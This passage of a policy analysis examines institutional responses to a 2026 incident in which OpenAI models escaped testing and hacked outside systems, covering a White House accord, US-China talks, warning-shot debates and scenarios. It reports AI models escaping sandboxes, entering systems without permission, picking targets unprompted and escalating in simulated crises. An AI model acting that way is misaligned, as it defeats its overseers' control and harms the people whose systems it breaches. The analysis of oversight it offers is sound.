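The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. The accord states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but for now it creates no legal duties, and it originally contained no dates.

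The government set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it had adopted a charter by mid-October. On 3 December it met the companies and announced the first deadlines. By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards in place and, in the White House's words, "aim to have" a board committee review its compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

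Congress had not passed any of the main bills on advanced AI by early December. The newsletter Transformer describes three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

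### Was the incident the cause?

Some of the steps that followed the disclosure had begun before it, as the dates show.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days from OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Trump and Xi agree to hold an AI dialogue | By 15 May | 67 before |
| Executive order on reviewing advanced models | 2 June | 49 before |
| OpenAI discloses its models' role | 21 July | 0 |
| OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports | 26 August | 36 after |
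| US–China agreement on dialogue and incident channel | 25 September | 66 after |
| White House accord | 29 September | 70 after |
| First deadlines announced | 3 December | 135 after |

The incident cannot have caused the dialogue with China. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two presidents' agreement in May promised to end a two-year freeze. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would take place before Xi's visit. Reuters cited several sources, so the planning must have started earlier.

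The incident channel is harder to judge. In May, Bessent talked about a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. By September, the Americans were proposing that the countries warn each other about incidents involving their own models. July's events could well have prompted that shift.

The idea of a U.S.-China channel for AI incidents was not new. After the May summit, the article *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* described plans by IAPS, an American AI policy institute, for a "lightweight, but formalized" system of incident notices. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* set out a more complete design, with shared definitions, routine exchanges of information, notification procedures, and joint reviews after incidents. An incident channel might have been on the September agenda even without the July incident.

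No official account shows that the incident persuaded either government. Experts at CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cited it as a reason for sustained communication, but they did not make the decision.

The 66 days are hard to compare fairly with the 235 days it took to sign the hotline agreement in 1963 or the 153 days for the Chernobyl notification convention in 1986. Xi's visit was scheduled before OpenAI disclosed anything, and leaders need something to announce at a summit. The earlier figures also count the days to signed texts with defined duties. A fairer comparison would count to the day the AI channel carries its first message, which may still be far off.

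The link to the accord is stronger. The companies promised to stop their models from hacking systems "in unintended ways", which describes what OpenAI's models had done. The accord also covers models in training, whereas the June order seeks early access to models that companies plan to release. The order's framework would probably have missed the model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI never meant to release, but this is hard to confirm because the framework was not public. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking Trump to publish it.

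Other incidents also contributed. In August Meta disclosed that a model had reached beyond its test environment. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models had entered outside systems without permission. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as a response to the whole run of failures. This fits the research DeLeo and colleagues cite, in which opportunities for change open as experience of a problem builds up. OpenAI's incident may still have mattered most, because it was unusually large and gave other companies a reason to check their own records.

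Anthropic had also disclosed an escape in April, in which a model that should not have been able to send email emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park. No accord followed that disclosure. By September there were several such cases, including one in which the victim was a company, and an election was five weeks away.

In a September poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% favoured slowing development. Communities were also objecting to new data centres, which made AI awkward for Republicans before the November elections. The incidents best explain why the accord mentions hacking, but the election may explain why Trump signed it in September, in front of reporters.

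OpenAI's own changes have the clearest cause, since the company says it made them because of the incident. But it also cites the growing abilities of its next model, Astra.

### The case that this is real institution-building

Governments often lose interest in a problem once the news moves on, but the task force met the companies a month after the election and gave them deadlines, which suggests the accord was more than a campaign event. The task force has a charter, a senior chairman and regular dealings with companies that build many of the most capable American models. By February, outsiders should be able to tell whether the companies met their first deadlines.

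The first two layers of the accord also address what went wrong in July, when nobody was monitoring the tests and the people who first saw the message board did not reach those who could have stopped the runs. An outside auditor might notice when a company neglects these controls.

Successful institutions have started modestly before. The nuclear companies founded INPO themselves, and it took years to show that it could discipline a member. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing the development of the most advanced AI, signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord also leaves room for legislation, and companies that already have auditors and written standards would more easily accept a law based on them.

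A narrow agenda may help the talks with China. IAPS argues that such dialogues last when the two sides meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and each get something useful from the talks. By leaving out chip controls, the two governments avoided a dispute that could have taken over the discussion.

### The case that it is self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. Basu describes it as formalising self-regulation. Before the text came out, Gold and Talcott (2026) raised the question of enforcement in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. The later deadlines do not answer it, because they are only promises and a company can miss one without breaking the law.

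So far the accord has nothing like the regulator and the insurer that backed INPO. The threat of regulation is also less convincing because President Trump told reporters in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, since he wanted to preserve America's lead over China. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, gave $25 million with his wife to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the task force also has to reconcile deeply divided factions in the Cabinet.

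The METR investigation suggests what a voluntary audit might be like. OpenAI chose the investigators, set the dates they could examine and decided which questions to exclude. The investigators were respected, unpaid and critical, yet they admitted that wanting to be invited back had influenced some of their decisions. An auditor who depends on the company for fees as well as access could be influenced more. Ajeya Cotra of METR said after the investigation that the public should not have to rely on companies to invite outsiders in.

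Internal oversight has limits too. OpenAI's board had a Safety and Security Committee before July, so the company already had something like the accord's fourth layer. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company needed someone who could overrule the executives, and adding another internal team would not by itself provide that.

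At the end of 2026, the accord is best described as companies policing themselves on a government timetable. This is more than they promised in July. It could grow into something stronger, or it could fail, as voluntary oversight of the investment banks did. The bills in Congress would back the accord with a regulator, so whether they pass may matter more than whether each company hires an auditor by December 31.

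### How much of the durability test applies yet?

The accord already fails the first test of durability because it has no legal force. It is only now coming into use, and a company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not begun work. A better check in early 2027 would be whether the auditors have seen the companies' internal tests, where the incident started, and whether any company has changed its plans because of the auditors' findings.

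The task force already had another AI problem to discuss at the December meeting, because AI companies had recently found weaknesses in cryptography. The participants repeated the government's view that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The government and the companies were at least talking, but they did not disagree, so the meeting did not test whether the accord can restrain anyone.

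OpenAI's fixes are the easiest to call "in use", although the evidence is mostly the company's own account. OpenAI has not yet had to keep them in place through a disruptive false alarm, a race to release a model or a change of chief executive. Staff may follow the 30-minute rule readily in the months after an embarrassing incident, for example, but less readily if dozens of pauses turn out to have been unnecessary.

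Neither government has published evidence that the channel with China is open. Even once it opens, a routine test message will prove only that the equipment works. The hard test will come when a model does something dangerous and the government of its home country, which finds out first, has to decide whether to alert the other.

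## Would a graver AI warning shot have the same effect?

The July incident did limited damage and led to no new federal law. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that some AI security experts had long thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would create enough public pressure to make policymakers act. If those experts are right, a worse incident should produce a stronger response. Others doubt that people would understand such an incident correctly, and some think governments could act without one.

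### Will a serious incident force governments to act?

Events since July give some support to those who expect a graver warning shot to have the same effect. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the incident might not bring regulation by itself, but came only months after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find security flaws had alarmed American officials. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes two bipartisan proposals in Congress. One would make AI developers publish safety cases, report critical incidents and submit to audits, and the other would require them to be able to turn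 their models off quickly. The post adds that it may be too soon to credit the hack with either proposal.

But more harm has not always brought more attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Digital Spirits, describes an attacker who used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker stole hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. Claude also identified a water utility's control systems as a target without being asked, but few journalists or policymakers reacted to the attack.

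The essay suggests that the July incident got attention partly because the AI companies themselves said it mattered. Lesser-known security firms had reported the details of the Mexican attacks, and Anthropic had described an earlier escape by Mythos deep in a 244-page document. This explanation is plausible, but the Mexican attacks also involved foreign victims and a human attacker, so American officials could regard them as ordinary crime abroad.

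Even a disaster might not persuade people who now think the risk is tiny. In a forecasting study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%, and said they would raise that estimate to only 0.25% after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. Perhaps the increase was so small because they assumed that such a disaster would provoke a strong response, which would keep the later risk low.

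### Will people draw the right lesson?

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, think a clear warning may never come. They want the world not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably come from a weaker system. AI companies could then offer a stronger system as the remedy. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, the companies might say they had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

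Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to bad AI behaviour that grows gradually. The first escape attempts happen in artificial tests and are easy to dismiss, and by the time more competent ones happen, such attempts are no longer news. A big shock might not help either. Covid-19 did not lead to a global ban on the riskiest virus research, although many experts thought a laboratory leak was possible. After the September 11 attacks, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks but which some officials had already wanted to remove. Yudkowsky and Soares find some hope in this example, because politicians who had prepared could similarly use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence.

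People drew conflicting lessons from the July incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted models with fewer restrictions, because American ones had blocked legitimate security work and his company had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, thought governments were more likely to restrict models that anyone can download. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, called attempts at control futile and wanted policy to focus on defence. FAI, an American think tank, took almost the opposite view, that the main lesson was the failure of control rather than the model's skill at hacking.

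However, the response was less perverse than Yudkowsky and Soares feared. OpenAI paused some of its training instead of speeding up, and the White House accord covered models in training, the stage at which the failure had happened. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI companies cannot learn from accidents as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, because nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its causes the way engineers traced the fire to probable faults in the cabin. The outside investigators did trace how OpenAI's agents communicated and why they attacked, but they worked mainly from what the agents wrote, which gives limited assurance about the next model.

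### Could leaders act without a disaster?

A more hopeful argument is that politicians might act on AI before people die, which they usually don't do with other dangers, because their own lives would be at stake. Plane crashes and oil spills did not threaten them personally, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, so leaders who understood this would treat it like a possible war. Supporters of this view point out that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one.

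Some recent evidence suggests that a demonstration of what a model can do may be enough to get leaders' attention. The Trump administration started to abandon its hands-off approach to AI after Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April, three months before the Hugging Face incident. By early June it had agreed to talks with China and invited companies to let the government test models before release, though neither step required it to give up much.

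The nuclear example shows that fear of a technology can speed up a race as well as stop one. American and Soviet leaders understood the danger of the bomb and said they wanted disarmament, but they could not agree on terms and built thousands more. A leader who believes AI is deadly may also believe it would be deadlier in a rival's hands, and so race to build it first.

Others object to waiting at all. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. On that estimate, waiting for better evidence is extremely dangerous. Some campaigners add that hoping for a disaster is callous,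 and that people will recognise one as a warning only if somebody has already explained the danger to them.

The strongest objection to writing rules in advance is that they may address the wrong problem. Peter Wallich, formerly of Britain's AI Security Institute, noted after the July incident that most existing AI regulation did not cover models that companies use only internally. Legislators had acted early and still missed the kind of incident that occurred. This justifies revising the rules after each incident, but it is a weak reason to delay writing them, because drafting rules early gives officials text and expertise they can use when new rules become politically possible.

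### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use nuclear weapons as their main guide to military AI, but cite three differences from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories without the large physical plants that nuclear weapons need. It also changes much faster, so the technology may have advanced further by the time negotiators finish.

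Private ownership of AI makes treaties harder but domestic rules easier. The American government cannot reliably promise China anything about OpenAI's models unless it can make OpenAI comply, so a treaty limiting AI would first require a domestic regulator. But a government can give orders to a company, which it cannot do to a rival state. In June the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to disable Mythos and a related public model, Fable. It lifted the controls about two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards.

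Companies also face pressure from investors. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing possibly record-breaking share offerings while trying to reassure governments about their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A long pause would be expensive for either company, but a disaster at a competitor could cost it more if the public turned against the whole industry. Nuclear power companies supported INPO because they feared that kind of backlash. Despite the commercial pressure, OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers.

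Copying is a more serious obstacle. When the Soviet Union saw an American missile destroyed, it knew the missile was gone, but a company that deletes an AI model cannot easily prove that no copy remains. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone with enough computing power can run it, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2 on its own servers. An agreement between two governments, or among a few companies, would leave out many people who could use such a model dangerously.

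Verification is also weaker for AI. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will do something harmful. Researchers are studying what happens inside models, but their methods cannot yet settle a dispute between experts, let alone between governments that distrust each other.

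The cause of an AI disaster could also be harder to establish than the source of fallout from Chernobyl. Campaigners imagine an AI system killing intensive-care patients in several hospitals. In their scenario, one hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the real cause. In July, OpenAI took nine days after the break-in to realise that its models were responsible, even though it had full records of its own tests.

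Speed may matter most. Even Chernobyl's notification convention took five months to get signed. In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A treaty that defined a dangerous model by its present abilities could be out of date before anyone signed it. A duty to report incidents would stay useful longer, because it depends on what a model has done.

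Some conditions are better for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union hid its 1983 false alarm for years, but Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in less than a month. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Few companies lead the field, and six signed the White House accord together. But these advantages are fragile. No law required OpenAI to disclose its incident, the dialogue with China is untested, and no Chinese developer signed the accord.

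Most of the differences make a limitation treaty harder. They are much less of an obstacle to a crisis channel or an incident agreement, because neither requires a government to count copies of a model or prove what the model can do.

### A warning with the remedy ready

In December 2026 AI produced a different kind of warning, about cryptography. Most secure internet traffic relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves, the two most common methods. Nobody has built one that powerful, but the American standards agency, NIST, has approved "post-quantum" standards that use different mathematics.

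Two separate discoveries became public within a week, and people confused them. On 30 November Anthropic published research that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw no practical way to break the standards but was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry to upgrade quickly.

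Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found these weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

Others also responded quickly. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) shows that eight large technology companies endorsed the government's guidance on the day it came out. The next day, NIST said it would soon set earlier dates for retiring the old standards. The full response time is unknown because Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping the exact dates of their discoveries secret.

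This speed was possible because the work had begun years earlier, for another reason. An executive order in June had already moved the federal deadline for the switch from 2035 to 2030, and new national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that AI could hardly have become good at codebreaking at a better time, unless it undermined all the replacements too. The switch is also closer to a domestic fix than to an agreement with a rival, because an American bank can protect its customers' data whether or not China does the same.

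But the replacements can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos helped the company's researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no working system yet relied on. Otto reports that the NSA stresses being able to replace an algorithm as much as choosing a strong one.

Neither the government nor the companies named the affected algorithms, and this secrecy also led to increasingly dire speculation, as Johnson (2026) describes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

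Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, fears that panic will produce an upgrade as large as the one before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing. Such a rush could knock out important systems. Experts who spoke to Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. Businesses can stay calm and still move quickly, but a frightened manager may hear only the advice to hurry.

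The companies also argued against slowing legitimate cryptographic research, saying that adversaries could make the same discoveries. They may be right, but their response is still close to what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted, since the companies proposed to answer a dangerous ability with faster defence rather than slower AI.

Loss of control over AI has no equivalent of the post-quantum cryptography standards. Companies can isolate models, monitor them and shut them down, but nobody has a proven method of making a highly capable model stay within its limits. After a grave incident, officials could quickly adopt audits, reporting rules or shutdown powers, because drafts of these measures already exist, but they could not order every company to adopt a proven technical fix.

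### Three scenarios

The estimates below are inferences from how governments and industries responded to earlier events. They are rough because there are few cases and AI differs from all of them.

| Scenario | Most likely institution | How soon | How durable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another contained escape | Domestic fixes, tighter voluntary standards and perhaps a reporting law | Days or weeks for fixes; a year or more for a law | Low unless a law or regulator backs them |
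| Mass harm traced to one company | A national regulator and an industry inspection body | Days for emergency orders; six months to two years for the rest | High for a regulator; low for emergency orders |
| Ambiguous incident between the US and China | A better crisis channel or an incident agreement | Under a year if both leaders are badly frightened; otherwise two to five years, or never | High on paper; uncertain in use |

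**Another contained escape.** Suppose models escape from another company in 2027, break into a few outside systems and do little damage. The company would probably repair the fault within weeks, as OpenAI and NORAD did, and the White House task force might add a deadline or a standard to the accord. The public might react less than in 2026, because people tend to find harmless near misses reassuring. A reporting law is the most plausible new legislation, since the gap it would fill is well known and the bills are ready. A treaty is very unlikely, because neither the American nor the Chinese government would see much danger to itself.

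The response could also make the next incident harder to discover. Fifteen attorneys general had good reason to demand OpenAI's records, but if companies that come forward mainly face investigations and lawsuits, others may look less carefully for escapes by their own models. NASA's reporting system for pilots avoided this problem by protecting people who reported honest mistakes. Legislators might also restrict models' hacking ability and neglect the problem of controlling them. Schneier warns that if American models become less useful for security work, defenders will turn to Chinese ones.

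**Mass harm traced to one company.** Suppose instead that a model running hospital systems causes several hundred deaths, and records clearly show which company was at fault. Because this would be a disaster rather than a near miss, the better comparisons are the TWA crash, Chernobyl and the financial crisis. The power companies founded INPO about nine months after Three Mile Island, and Congress regulated most derivatives 22 months after the rescue of AIG. An AI regulator with the power to stop a model could plausibly arrive about as quickly. Other AI companies would have a strong reason to support inspections, because customers and investors might stop trusting all of them.

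Clear blame would help domestic regulation but could hinder an international agreement, because other governments might treat the deaths as one country's failure, as they treated the Three Mile Island accident. If the harm crossed borders, a convention on reporting AI accidents would become much more likely, perhaps within one to three years. Agreeing on one would probably take longer than it did after Chernobyl, because no AI agency has the IAEA's membership, technical staff and draft guidelines. Once in force, the convention could last for decades, since it would place little burden on its members.

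The government could act without waiting for any of this. It could order a model's withdrawal within days, as it did with Anthropic's in June. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, reports the argument that export controls already work as a kill switch for advanced AI, with serious due-process problems. A sudden shutdown could also hurt hospitals or utilities that depend on the model. Permanent rules written in the same hurry might be so expensive that only the largest companies could comply. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, warns against using the danger as an excuse to entrench American AI companies or escalate the rivalry with Beijing.

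**An ambiguous incident between the United States and China.** Suppose that during a dispute over Taiwan, AI agents disable part of one country's power network. They seem to be running on servers in the other country, whose government denies ordering an attack. It might be lying, or a company there might have lost control of its models, perhaps without the government's knowledge.

Most of the closest precedents, such as the false alarm of 1979 and the *Walker* collisions, suggest a slow response or none. The hotline came much faster, but only after the Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders and both had made concessions. If an AI crisis ended the same way, the most likely result would be a better crisis channel, because both sides would have just needed one. Limits on AI itself would still be unlikely. The channel would probably remain formally in place, but China has refused calls and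 suspended talks when relations were bad, so the Americans could not count on an answer.

The greatest danger is that one side retaliates before anyone knows what happened. Leaders in a crisis might have only hours to find out, far less time than OpenAI took in July. AI could also influence the decision to retaliate. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment in which five language models led countries in simulated crises. All of them tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are now old and nothing real was at stake, so the result is weak evidence of how today's systems would behave. It is still a reason to be careful about letting AI recommend a response within minutes.

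The United States and China could make a modest agreement like the accidents agreement of 1971. Each would promise to notify the other of escaped models that the other might mistake for an attack, without inspections or limits on what anyone builds. Sending such a notice would be hard because a government would have to admit, in the middle of a crisis, that it or one of its companies had lost control of a powerful system. Officials would find that easier if they had already been exchanging routine notices about minor escapes.
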